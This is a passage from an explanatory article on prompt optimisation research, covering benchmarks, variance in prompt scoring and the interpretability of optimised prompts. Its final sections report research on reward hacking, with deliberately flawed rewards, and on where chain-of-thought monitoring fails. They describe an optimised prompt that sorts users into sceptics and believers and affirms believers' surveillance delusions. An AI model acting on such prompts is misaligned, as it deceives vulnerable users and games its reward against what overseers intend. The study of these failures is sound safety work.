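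Khan calls this reversal the Prompting Inversion. The GPT-5 result is fairly solid, with 79 errors under the strict rules and 48 under the step-by-step prompt, but the GPT-4o result rests on a difference of four problems. GPT-5 also made 79 errors with no instructions, so the strict rules did no harm relative to that baseline. Despite the paper's title, a short request to think step by step reduced GPT-5's errors by 39%.

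Khan ran each problem once, on one type of task and one company's models, without an optimiser. An optimiser that tried all three prompts on GPT-5 would have chosen the step-by-step one. The inversion is therefore a reason to repeat the search for each new model, but only a weak argument against searching.

### Do large models need to be told to be brief?

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, argues that large models need *more* careful prompting. He ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks and found 115 on which the small models did better than the large ones. He then told seven of the models to keep their answers short, for example under 50 words in mathematics. On the 115 problems, Llama-3.1-405B's accuracy rose from 41.5% to 67.2%. The four large models together gained 26.3 points, while the three small ones lost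 3.1.

These 115 problems are only 7.7% of the 1,485, so Llama's gain on them would add two points to its overall score if nothing else changed. Hakim didn't test whether brevity causes new errors on the other 1,370.

Choosing problems that the large models had failed also exaggerates their gain. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right, and an irrelevant change of wording flips ten answers, five in each direction. The overall score stays at 80, but the score on the 20 problems the model had failed rises from 0% to 25%. The same effect should have lowered the small models' scores, because Hakim chose problems they had done well on. The small models lost only 3.1 points, so some of the large models' gain is probably real.

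Hakim also chose the large models partly because they tended to over-elaborate, and he describes the narrowing of the gap as an upper-bound estimate. On two benchmarks, brevity put the large models ahead of the small ones, but those results come from 13 and 11 problems. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, it slightly widened the large models' deficit. The experiment shows that a very large model can make mistakes that a one-line instruction fixes, but it doesn't show that such mistakes are common.

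### Eight models on the same chess puzzles

Khan and Hakim wrote their prompts by hand. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez et al., 2026) tested six optimisers on eight target models. The search used 559 puzzles, and the final test used another 559. Every search started from the prompt "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The target model received the position and a list of legal moves, and a puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right.

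The optimisers included GEPA, MIPROv2 and SIMBA, which compares successful and failed attempts, then adds a rule or a worked example. The table gives the average and standard deviation of three runs with the best optimiser for each model.

| Target model | Seed prompt (%) | After optimisation (%) | Best optimiser | Significant gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 ± 0.4 | 5.9 ± 0.4 | SIMBA | No |
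| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 ± 0.1 | 9.3 ± 0.5 | GEPA | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 ± 0.4 | 10.4 ± 0.9 | GEPA | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 ± 0.0 | 12.3 ± 1.2 | GEPA | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 ± 0.2 | 16.3 ± 0.3 | GEPA | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 ± 0.6 | 33.9 ± 1.0 | SIMBA | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 ± 0.4 | no improvement | none | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 ± 1.5 | 32.7 ± 1.1 | SIMBA | No |

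Prompt optimisation moved Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite from third place to first. With the seed prompt, it cost about a tenth as much per call as the two models it overtook. But the larger Gemini 3.5 Flash, which wrote prompts for the optimisers that needed a second model, solved 55.4% with the seed prompt, at 54 times Flash Lite's cost. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports a similar limit in citation checking, where GEPA improved Claude Haiku 4.5 but frontier models with the ordinary prompt stayed ahead.

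Lesort and colleagues didn't correct for the number of comparisons, but 14 of the 43 combinations in which the optimiser changed the prompt showed a significant gain, and chance alone would produce about two. Some individual results are unstable. For example, COPRO, which rewrites instructions using only their scores, raised Flash Lite to 29.1% on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

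A model's starting accuracy doesn't predict whether it gains. The models that improved started at 7%, 8%, 14% and 26%, and those that didn't started at 6%, 12% and 32% (twice). Answer length may be a better predictor. With the seed prompt, Luna wrote about 1,500 tokens per move and Muse Spark about 8,200, and neither gained significantly. The other five models that write text used only 12 to 15 tokens, and three of them gained. (Jev picks from the list of legal moves instead of writing.) A model that already works through the position may benefit less from advice, and can also do worse with it. One method of adding worked examples cut Luna's accuracy from 31.7% to 23.2%.

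The improvements were also fairly specific to the model and task. Flash Lite's best prompt lowered the accuracy of five of the seven other models, although 31 of the 49 transfers between models helped at least slightly. In short games against the chess program Stockfish, the optimised prompts did not significantly improve the quality of the models' moves.

### Why a search can find nothing

In four of the chess combinations, the optimiser returned the seed prompt in all three runs. This may be because no better prompt exists, or because better prompts exist but the scores are too noisy to identify them. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two cases mathematically.

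Suppose an optimiser tests N system prompts on one question and samples M answers with each. Prompt n has a true success rate pₙ, which the optimiser can only estimate. The expected variance of the measured scores is

(N − 1)/N × average of pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + variance of the true pₙ.

The first term is noise from differences between answers to the same prompt, and it shrinks as M grows. The second term comes from real differences between the prompts, which the optimiser needs to detect. Here are two invented cases with two prompts and 16 answers each.

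| | Clear difference | Slight difference |
|---|---|---|
| True success rates | 30% and 70% | 48% and 52% |
| Variance from the answers | 0.0066 | 0.0078 |
| Variance between the prompts | 0.0400 | 0.0004 |
| Chance of choosing the better prompt | 99% | 59% |

In the second case, the choice is only a little better than a coin toss. Raising the chance of choosing the better prompt to 95% would take about 850 answers per prompt. In a search with hundreds of candidates, the choices would mostly reflect noise.

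With a small Qwen model as the target, Gao and colleagues found that the variance between prompts was larger than the noise on IFBench, which tests whether answers meet precise constraints, but smaller than the noise on AIME, a mathematics competition. Both GEPA and a prompter trained by reinforcement learning worked on IFBench and failed on AIME.

More test questions normally make the scores more reliable, but they can also hide the differences between prompts if different prompts do better on different questions.

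| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Prompt B | 30% | 70% | 50% |

If two prompts each do better on a different question by the same amount, either question alone easily separates them, but scoring them on both makes them look identical, however many answers the optimiser samples. On AIME, adding questions reduced the variance between prompts faster than it reduced the noise. On IFBench, the variance and the noise fell at the same rate, because a prompt that helped with one question tended to help with others.

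When a prompt is optimised, newly right and newly wrong answers often seem to largely cancel out in the overall score. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) counted how many answers changed between right and wrong when they optimised prompts for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 Mini. In five of nine experiments, the number of changed answers was at least five times the net change. In one case, 17 answers changed, nine in one direction and eight in the other, for a net change of one.

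*p1* addresses this by training on fewer questions. Gao and colleagues estimate the variance between prompts for every pair of questions, subtract the noise, and keep a pair with a high value. They then train the prompter on only those two questions, using the same reinforcement learning as before.

| Method | Trained on | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | none | 47.0% | 54.4% |
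| GEPA | 30 questions | 46.9% | 54.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 30 questions | 47.2% | 54.6% |
| p1 | top-ranked pair | 54.0% | 62.2% |
| p1 | another high-ranked pair | 50.1% | 57.2% |
| p1 | one question | 47.8% | 55.2% |
| p1 | a different single question | 45.0% | 51.3% |

A gain of seven points from two training questions is surprising, and the other rows show that the result depends heavily on which questions are used. An optimiser trained only on Question 1 above would choose prompt A, which is no better overall. On AIME, the prompt that did best on the top-ranked pair also happened to be broadly useful. It told the model to write out its raw thoughts, including doubts, dead ends and alternative approaches. The model was a version of Qwen that doesn't reason at length by default, so the prompt may have brought out behaviour that reasoning models already show. With a smaller Qwen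 model, the best gain on AIME 2025 was only 1.4 points.

On IFBench, where the full set of 64 questions already gave a clear signal, training on fewer questions reduced the gain. Accuracy was 35.0% without optimisation, 39.5% after training on all 64 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 35.7% with four.

### Tests on more recent models

Prompt optimisation can still help reasoning models, even on mathematics. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on two reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On 250 competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. Part of DeepSeek's gain came from better formatting, as the share of its answers in a readable format rose from 90.4% to 94.0%.

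HotpotQA, where GEPA had made its largest gain with GPT-4.1 Mini, gave the opposite result. In this version of the task, the models received the relevant documents mixed with irrelevant ones, and the one-line seed prompt apparently left little room for improvement. GEPA lowered DeepSeek's score slightly, from 81.5 to 80.9, and returned the seed prompt unchanged for Qwen. A careful hand-written prompt lowered both models' scores by more than two points.

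In *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026), GEPA raised GPT-6's score on a financial analysis task from 70.4 to 84.4 but changed the smaller qwen3.8-flash's score by only 0.2 points. The stronger model gained more, the reverse of the pattern in the Qwen 2.5 experiment. About a quarter of GPT-6's gain came from a part of the prompt that restated the scoring rules. The tests normally had only 20 examples, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

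Prompt optimisation brought little improvement on a harder practical task at Airbnb. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for known security flaws in the company's code. After one round of optimisation, the three models found 131 flaws in 267 attempts, up from 124. No model's gain was significant, even though the optimiser had seen descriptions of the missed flaws and the final test used the same cases. Airbnb already used the starting prompt in production, so people had probably fixed its easier problems.

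With closed models, a change in the service can also look like an effect of the prompt. Yang and Li ran the same prompt twice on graduate-level science questions, 48 hours apart. The score fell from 87.3% to 65.0%, apparently because the provider had changed something, and later recovered. That drop is larger than most gains from prompt optimisation, so the original and optimised prompts need to be tested on the same day.

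### What predicts a gain?

Yang and Li distinguish three reasons for a wrong answer: the model lacks the knowledge, runs out of tokens, or misunderstands what the task requires. They argue that a prompt can fix only the third. When they limited answers to 150 tokens, none of the six approaches they tried raised the score. On the science questions, GEPA ran 28 rounds of revision without accepting a new prompt.

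The first category has exceptions, because a prompt can supply knowledge if the same few facts help with many questions, as FAPO's prompt did for GPT-5. In Yang and Li's test on very hard exam questions, GEPA added specialist facts to the prompt, such as a notation for molecules, but they didn't help on new questions, probably because each question needed different knowledge.

The gain also depends on how much a model reasons by default. Singhal and colleagues believed that most of a prompt's effect comes from guiding the reasoning, so they chose benchmarks on which their target model did much better with more reasoning effort, then ran it at low effort. They therefore measured their large gains under favourable conditions, and a developer might get some of the same benefit by turning up the reasoning setting. The starting prompt matters too. When the models in that experiment revised prompts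 they had written themselves, the average gain was at most three points, except in one case where the first prompts were poor.

Before paying for a full search, a developer can get some indication of whether it will help by writing several very different prompts and running each one several times on the same questions. The test is whether scores differ more between prompts than between runs of the same prompt. When Gao and colleagues optimised prompts separately for each of ten AIME questions, the questions with more variance between prompts showed larger gains in training. If a dozen varied prompts all score about the same, a longer search probably won't find a much better one, unless the optimiser can use information that none of those prompts contained.

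## Can a person tell from an optimised prompt why it works?

A search can find that one prompt scores higher than another without showing why. Someone who knows the reason can repair the prompt when it fails, shorten it, or adapt it to a new task. Whether the text reveals the reason depends on three properties:

- The prompt is *readable* if it consists of ordinary phrases or sentences.
- It *states its strategy* if a reader can tell what the target model should do differently.
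- Its effects are *predictable* if a reader can say in advance how the score will change when someone deletes a given part.

Papers often call prompts "interpretable" without saying which of these they mean. In a table comparing methods, Deng and colleagues mark RLPrompt as interpretable, apparently because its prompts are made of real tokens rather than vectors. They also write that RLPrompt's best prompts are often gibberish.

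### Prompts that work but make no sense

One of RLPrompt's prompts for turning a negative review into a positive one is "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". One of its prompts for sorting news into topics, "imentariesariesaryary", isn't made of words, but RoBERTa-large was 80% accurate with it and 76.9% accurate with a hand-written prompt.

Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a prompt of T tokens it is

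(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T),

where each p is the probability the model gave to that token after seeing the earlier ones. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/10 and 1/1,000, the perplexity is 100, the same as if it had chosen both times among 100 equally likely tokens. RLPrompt's style-transfer prompts had an average perplexity of about 254,000 under GPT-2. GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so it considered these prompts even less likely than a random string would be if every token had the same probability. (The average hides a wide spread, with a standard deviation of 238,000.)

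Deng and colleagues then retrained the prompter, limiting it at each position to the 20 tokens to which GPT-2 assigned the highest probabilities. The average perplexity fell to 82. The table compares the two versions' results, averaged over three sets of prompts, with those of the best hand-written prompt. The target model was GPT-2-xl.

| | Any tokens | Likely tokens only | Best hand-written prompt |
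|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the review's content | 72.1 | 52.4 | 72.1 |
| Has the right sentiment | 94.2 | 96.2 | 94.8 |
| Reads fluently | 89.5 | 94.6 | 91.6 |
| Combined score | 61.4 | 46.7 | 62.3 |

The restriction lowered the combined score by almost 15 points, entirely because the rewritten reviews lost more of their content. One of the restricted prompts was "I love my life (". It is readable and sets a cheerful tone, but it contains no instruction to rewrite anything and so no strategy for the task.

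The best hand-written prompt scored as well as the gibberish, so readable prompts don't have to be worse. It introduces the review as "some text" and then announces a rewrite that is "more positive". But that takes about 15 words, and the prompter had only five tokens, which may be too few for a readable instruction.

Some of RLPrompt's prompts contain recognisable words, but these don't make the effects predictable. For news topics, Deng and colleagues assembled prompts from words that recurred in the learned ones. With RoBERTa-large, "Reviewer Stories" scored 81.0%, "StaffInformationStatement" scored 76.8%, and the two together scored 79.8%. A reader might recognise the words as newspaper vocabulary without guessing that removing "StaffInformationStatement" from the combined prompt would improve it.

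### Readable prompts with unexpected effects

Prompts written by full language models are nearly always readable, and many state a strategy, such as GEPA's instructions for a second search. GEPA also records the parent of every prompt, so a reader can compare a prompt with its parent and see how the score changed. However, one rewrite can change many sentences, and the change in score shows only their combined effect.

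A reader can badly misjudge an optimised prompt's effect. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's reward, it found a prompt containing trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins that lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10%. Someone reading that prompt might expect the trivia to be only slightly distracting, because every prompt had to keep all the information needed for the task and not contradict it.

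Agrawal and colleagues found the cause by reading the model's responses, most of which copied the answer placeholder from the formatting instruction. The cause wasn't apparent from the score or the prompt.

Even then, the explanation is incomplete. The original prompt contained the same placeholder, so the placeholder alone can't explain the drop. Agrawal and colleagues attribute it to the placeholder's interaction with the trivia, but GEPA had also reworded the formatting instruction. Separating the two effects would require testing the new wording without the trivia. The search was also designed to find harmful prompts, so the result shows that such effects are possible but doesn't establish that they are common.

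### Deleting lines one at a time

A person can test what a line does by deleting it and running the prompt again. This works on any closed model because it needs only the outputs, but the result can be misleading when lines depend on each other.

Suppose the shop gives refunds for lost parcels and uses this prompt:

1. You are an assistant at an online shop.
2. Sort this email into refund, delivery or other.
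3. A parcel is lost if it is more than 14 days late.
4. If the parcel is lost, answer refund.

The customers say how late their parcels are, but never call them lost. Here are invented results for 100 emails.

| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All four lines | 80 |
| Without line 1 | 80 |
| Without line 2 | 10 |
| Without line 3 | 60 |
| Without line 4 | 60 |
| Without lines 3 and 4 | 60 |

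Deleting line 3 costs 20 correct answers, and so does deleting line 4. Someone who added these up would expect to lose 40 by deleting both, but the loss is still 20. The definition is useless without the rule, and the rule is useless without the definition. The size of this interaction is

(both lines) − (without line 3) − (without line 4) + (without either) = 80 − 60 − 60 + 60 = 20.

It would be zero if the effects of the two lines simply added up.

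Repetition causes the opposite error. If lines 3 and 4 both contained the instruction to answer "refund" when a parcel is more than 14 days late, in different words, deleting either one would change nothing. Deleting both would still lose 20 answers, so the interaction would be −20. A person who tested each line separately would conclude that neither mattered. The same problem can make sanitisation fail, because another line may still produce the unwanted behaviour after someone deletes the line that describes it.

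Testing every combination of lines would show how they interact, but a four-line prompt has 16 possible versions and a 20-line prompt has more than a million. Testing 20 lines singly and in pairs takes only 210 versions, but it can miss effects that involve three lines.

The results apply only to the task and model tested, because optimised prompts often lose their advantage on other tasks or models, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) also reports.

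### Measuring the effect of each segment

PMPO (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of the deletion test in its search. A language model marks up to five segments of the prompt, such as a rule or an example. The optimiser then masks each segment in turn and measures how the target model's loss changes.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If masking a segment lowers this probability from 50% to 25%, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.39, so the segment was helping. If the loss falls, the segment was doing harm or wasting space. For each of the three examples with the highest loss, the optimiser gives a language model these results and the example, and asks for four new versions of the prompt. It then keeps the version with the lowest loss.

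The loss can reveal effects too small to change any answers. Masking also seems to help the optimiser modestly. With Qwen2.5-14B as the target, the full method averaged 80.6% accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 79.1% without masking. This comparison doesn't test whether a person reading the results would understand the prompt better.

PMPO mostly avoids interactions by instructing the language model to mark "relatively independent units" whose removal leaves the rest coherent. In the shop's prompt, the model should therefore leave lines 3 and 4 unmarked or treat them as one segment. If it masks them separately, their shared effect will count twice or, if they repeat each other, both will look useless.

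PMPO is also a poor fit for closed models because it needs the probability of an answer that the experimenter supplies, and the interfaces that return log probabilities usually do so only for tokens the model has generated. An optimiser could supply the correct answer one token at a time and request the next token's probability, but Zhao and colleagues advise against this because it is slow and uses many tokens.

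Researchers optimised a prompt on the open model Qwen2.5-32B and gave it to three closed models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o). All three improved on a task about following directions. But the measurements behind the prompt were made on Qwen, and a segment that helps Qwen may do nothing for GPT-4o.

### Editing segment by segment

SAPO (Kulin, Zhuravlev and colleagues, 2026, *From Monolithic to Modular*) works from outputs alone. It divides every prompt into a role ("You are…"), the context, the task instructions and the output format. In each round, SAPO gives a language model the five best and five worst results from 150 training examples. The model decides which segments are weak and writes five new prompts that should mainly change those segments. SAPO accepts the best new prompt only if it improves the validation score. If two candidates tie, SAPO chooses the one that differs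 least from the current prompt.

The language model uses ten examples to judge which segments are weak, but this judgement isn't a measurement. It can also judge several segments weak and change them together, so a higher score can't always be attributed to one edit.

On GPT-4o mini, SAPO averaged 82.8 over five tasks, compared with 77.2 for GEPA. Kulin and colleagues credit the division into segments for this lead. But they didn't run the same loop with unrestricted rewrites, so something else in the design could be responsible.

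They ran a deletion test on the final prompts, removing the role or the output format, or restoring the original version of the other two segments. The table shows how many points each change added or subtracted. The tasks use different measures, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Task | No role | Original task instructions | Original context | No output format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
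| Questions about a passage | +2.1 | −6.4 | 0.0 | −2.8 |
| Sentiment of tweets | −7.4 | −3.9 | −1.6 | −8.4 |
| News summaries | −1.0 | −8.1 | +0.1 | −3.3 |
| Sentences using given words | −0.2 | −5.5 | −0.1 | −5.2 |
| School mathematics | −8.0 | −28.0 | 0.0 | +2.1 |

Restoring the original task instructions lowered every score, as most readers would expect. The other effects are harder to guess. Removing the role lowered the mathematics score by eight points but raised the score on questions about a passage by two. Removing the output format raised the mathematics score, even though Kulin and colleagues suggest that SAPO does well in mathematics because the task requires answers in a strict form. Perhaps the task instructions already covered the format, which would make this another example of two parts repeating each other, but changing one segment at a time can't show whether they did.

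*Promptimizer* (2025) describes a stricter form of local editing, for people who want to classify content by their own preferences. The prompt is a list of criteria for what to include and exclude. Like RPT, the system groups the target model's mistakes by their likely cause. For each group, a language model may add or edit one criterion. The system then shows the most accurate versions to the user, who decides what to keep.

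When two versions differ by a single criterion, the difference in their scores measures what that criterion adds to the rest of the prompt. A user can also check one new criterion much more easily than a complete rewrite. But a search that adds one line at a time can miss lines that work only together. If the shop's prompt started with just lines 1 and 2, adding line 3 or line 4 alone would leave the score at 60, so an optimiser that required an improvement would reject both.

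### A fixed set of reusable instructions

In *Prompt Codebooks*, Nath, Kumar and Lall (2026) build prompts from a list of 16 short instructions. For each input, one language model picks four instructions and another combines them into a prompt. During training, a critic compares the target model's answer with the correct one and writes separate feedback on the choice of instructions, how they were combined, and each of the four instructions. The optimiser then rewrites each part using only the feedback on that part. The 12 instructions that weren't chosen stay the same, so fixing one failure is less likely to disturb unrelated behaviour.

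On the six tasks from GEPA's original tests, this method averaged 58.7 with Qwen3 8B, and GEPA averaged 54.8. With Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 49.4 over three runs, compared with 44.5 for GEPA. Its prompts for Qwen were about half as long as GEPA's. However, the method writes a new prompt for every input, which could account for the improvement even if the critic often identified the wrong instruction as the problem.

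A reader can look through 16 instructions fairly quickly, and Nath and colleagues also report how often the prompts containing each one succeeded in training. On IFBench, the success rate was 81% for an instruction about checking the answer in several steps and 18% for one about word counts. The lower rate is not a good reason to delete the second instruction, because the language model probably chooses it for requests with word limits, which may be harder to satisfy. If such requests succeeded 10% of the time without the instruction and 18% with it, the instruction would be useful. Measuring its effect requires testing the same requests with and without it.

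The combined prompts can be harder to understand than the list. In one example, the user asks whether hardship can make a society more resilient and wants exactly two numbers in the answer. One of the four chosen instructions is about searching for prohibited words, although the user didn't prohibit any. The resulting prompt asks for a "dynamic narrative framework" and a "triple-check protocol", and repeats the demand for exactly two numbers. The target model complied by citing an unnamed study of "2 distinct communities" over "5 years". The prompt is readable, but the repeated demand alone might have been enough to get two numbers in the answer.

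### Rules with a known origin

iPOE starts from explanations of individual decisions. Li, Papay and Klinger (2026), in *iPOE*, use examples that have both a correct label and a reason for it, written by a person or a language model. In one example, someone felt bored while doing the dishes and explained: "I hate the repetitive nature of dishes. Ugh." A language model turned this into a guideline to choose "boredom" when a text expresses frustration with a repetitive task.

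The search begins with no guidelines. In each round, it draws a few from the collection and tries five changes: adding them, removing some of the current ones, replacing some, merging those for the same label, and shuffling the order. It keeps a change only if the training score rises. Since it can add several guidelines at once, it may find some that work only together.

The table gives F1 scores averaged over three small open models. F1 combines the share of items with a given label that the model finds and the share of its uses of that label that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The random guidelines come from the same kind of collection but were picked without any search.

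| Guidelines | Emotions | Health claims (HealthFC) | Health claims (HealthVer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Random, from human explanations | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Random, from model explanations | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| iPOE, from human explanations | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| iPOE, from model explanations | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

iPOE improved all three averages, although the HealthFC result comes from only 75 test examples. On HealthVer, most of the gain came from the two smaller models. The largest, Qwen3-30B, started at 0.63 and reached at most 0.68.

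The explanations written by a language model were about as useful as those written by people. This doesn't show that they describe how the target model makes decisions, because the language model received the correct label and had to justify it. Its explanations are plausible reasons for that label, but may have little to do with how any model would have reached it.

A reader can trace a guideline back to the example it came from, at least until iPOE merges it with others, but can't tell from this whether the guideline helps. On HealthVer, random guidelines lowered the average from 0.48 to about 0.4, even though each one was a readable rule based on a correctly labelled example. Those guidelines came from HealthFC because HealthVer has no human explanations, but the ones from model explanations did worse. A guideline's value can also depend on its position, which is why iPOE tries shuffling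 them. To find out whether a sensible-looking rule improves a prompt, a person still has to run the prompt without it.

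## Can optimised prompts reveal reward hacking and help remove it?

People may recognise that a line in a prompt tells the model to cheat even if they can't predict how much the line adds to the prompt's score. Suppose the shop's assistant also answers the emails it sorts, and the reward is the share of customers who give the answer a thumbs-up. A search may find that promising refunds the shop won't pay earns more thumbs-up than answering correctly. Raising the reward in a way its designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

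In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll argue that reward hacks are easier to find and remove when a model learns through its prompt than when it learns through its weights. They did the research through MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors.

### Why a learned hack should show up in the prompt

Reinforcement learning on the model itself stores what the model learns in its weights, which nobody can read directly. People often try to catch reward hacking in such a model by monitoring its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Biddulph and Carroll point out several weaknesses in this approach. Some models write no reasoning, or write it in a form people can't follow. A model can also make a quick decision, such as whether to flatter someone, without writing anything about it. The model writes its reasoning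 only after it receives an input, so nobody can use that reasoning to check in advance how it will handle a rare input. Someone who finds a hack also has no direct way to remove it from the weights while keeping the useful things the model learned.

Prompt optimisation leaves the weights fixed, so everything the search has learned is in the prompt. If a hack raises the reward, Biddulph and Carroll expect the optimiser to write a plain-English instruction to hack. Before anyone uses the prompt, a person can read it and delete the instruction. Biddulph and Carroll call methods that store their updates in readable form "legible learning".

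The argument should appeal especially to users of closed models, because a developer who optimises a prompt always has the whole prompt, even if the company hides the model's chain of thought.

However, although the new text must cause any change in the model's behaviour when the weights are fixed, it doesn't have to describe that change, as GEPA's harmful trivia showed. Only experiments can show how often optimised prompts describe the hacks they cause.

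### Three rewards with deliberate flaws

Biddulph and Carroll built three test settings, each with a reward that pays for bad behaviour.

| Setting | Task | What the flawed reward encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Half of them include a hint that points to a wrong answer. | Following the hint if there is one, and answering correctly otherwise |
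| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to simulated users who ask about false or speculative ideas. The model sees "memories" of how each user treated earlier AI advice. | Agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically, but not with sceptical ones |
| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases, such as "rock", "roll" and "dice" (rock and roll, roll the dice), then criticise each link. | Insisting that every link is sound |

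The flaw in Word Chain is that a language model grades the links after reading the criticism. An honest remark about a weak link can lead the grader to reject that link, so expressing confidence earns a higher score than admitting a weakness.

Targeted Sycophancy imitates what can happen when a company trains a model on its users' ratings. Flattery works on only some users, so training can reward the model for identifying who is gullible.

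In each setting, Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA to find a system prompt and also trained models by reinforcement learning on the same kind of reward.

### Did the prompts describe the hacks?

Biddulph and Carroll compared the two approaches across a range of hacking rates. They checked whether GEPA's optimised prompts described the hack and whether the trained models' chains of thought mentioned it. In all three settings, prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack "in a significant majority of cases". Trained models with similar hacking rates mentioned it less consistently.

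In Targeted Sycophancy, the trained models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they didn't believe the user's delusion, but very rarely mentioned that they were treating trusting users differently. By contrast, GEPA's prompt described the whole procedure. A model that followed this prompt also described the strategy in its chain of thought, probably because it was working through written instructions.

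The choice of settings favours prompts in this comparison. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose settings in which a model can hack without reasoning about it, where monitoring the chain of thought works worst. Hacking a programming task usually takes planning, which tends to show in the reasoning, so prompts might have little or no advantage on such tasks.

The two measures also count different things, because one prompt applies to every response, while each response has its own chain of thought. If the prompt fails to describe a hack, a reader of the prompt misses it entirely, but a reader of the chains of thought may need only one that reveals it. If one response in five mentioned the hack, independently of the others, someone who read 20 would have a 99% chance of seeing it mentioned. A lower rate of disclosure per response therefore matters less than it seems, at least for a hack that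 affects many inputs. For a hack that affects only rare inputs, the prompt is the better place to look.

Another approach is to train a model, before reinforcement learning begins, to acknowledge in its reasoning when a hint influences its answer, as Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Only the company that owns a closed model can train it this way.

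### Deleting the hack

Sanitisation means deleting the parts of an optimised prompt that describe unwanted behaviour and keeping the rest. Biddulph and Carroll illustrate it with one of the Targeted Sycophancy prompts.

The optimised prompt instructs the model to read the user's memories and classify the user as a "Skeptic", who consults professionals or checks facts, or a "Believer", who acts on AI advice without review. It tells the model to treat a Skeptic's suspicion as a delusion, a stress reaction or an error of thinking, and a Believer's as objectively true. In one of the prompt's examples, a user thinks that their tiles are tracking them. A Skeptic is told that there is no scientific evidence for this and advised to see a mental health professional, while a Believer is told that industrial surveillance is well documented and advised to buy signal-blocking pouches.

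A shortened version of the prompt drops most of the rules on style and the sample replies. It keeps the criteria for sorting users and a brief guideline for answering each type. Sanitisation then removes the criteria and everything about believers. What remains is an instruction to point out the lack of scientific evidence, cite psychology, neuroscience, stress and fatigue, and make professional-sounding recommendations such as therapy. Every user now gets the same treatment. (Biddulph and Carroll combined shortening and sanitisation only for this illustration. In their experiments they did not run them together, and a language model did the deleting.)

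Two rewards are used to measure the effect: the proxy reward, which is the flawed score that the optimiser raises, and the true reward, which measures what people want. After sanitisation, the proxy reward generally fell, the true reward rose and the model hacked less often.

These invented results for 100 of the shop's emails show the same pattern. The optimiser has added a useful instruction to check the delivery date and a harmful one to promise angry customers a refund.

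| Prompt | Thumbs-up (proxy reward) | Correct answers (true reward) | False promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 60 | 60 | 2 |
| Optimised prompt | 85 | 50 | 35 |
| Sanitised prompt | 70 | 72 | 3 |

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses this divergence as a practical sign that the optimiser has gone too far, which happens when a step raises the average proxy reward, Ĵ, but lowers the average true reward, J. The search in the table does this, raising Ĵ from 60 to 85 and lowering J from 60 to 50. A gap between Ĵ and J isn't enough by itself, because a judge that adds five points to every score still ranks all the answers correctly, so an optimiser that raises this judge's scores also improves the answers.

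The table also shows why sanitisation has to come after the search. The sanitised prompt is the best of the three for the shop, but an optimiser that scores prompts only by the thumbs-up would choose the unsanitised one. If the search continued from the sanitised prompt, it would probably add the false promises back.

### Fixing the reward instead

Fixing the reward and searching again is a more lasting remedy. Biddulph and Carroll suggest using optimised prompts to find the bugs. Designers who read a prompt from Hinted MMLU would learn about the hints and could remove them from the questions. In Word Chain, they could delete the model's commentary before passing the links to the grader. Any model later trained on the same task would also benefit.

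Reading the prompts can also reveal milder effects of the reward. The Targeted Sycophancy prompts often recommend sending sceptical users to mental health professionals. Biddulph and Carroll trace this to a line in the reward for these users, which requires the response to "suggest talking to a human".

That advice had made sense for one type of user, but deleting the hack left it in the sanitised prompt, where it applies to everyone. The model might tell a user with a reasonable suspicion, say that a television is recording what they watch, that there is no evidence and that they should consider therapy. The simulated users asked only about false or speculative ideas, so the test would rarely penalise such a reply. Somebody would need to rewrite the advice before a real service could use the prompt.

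### Learning from a trained teacher

In two of the three settings, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll suggest this is because GEPA makes a few large changes while reinforcement learning makes many small ones, and because some strategies may be hard to put into words.

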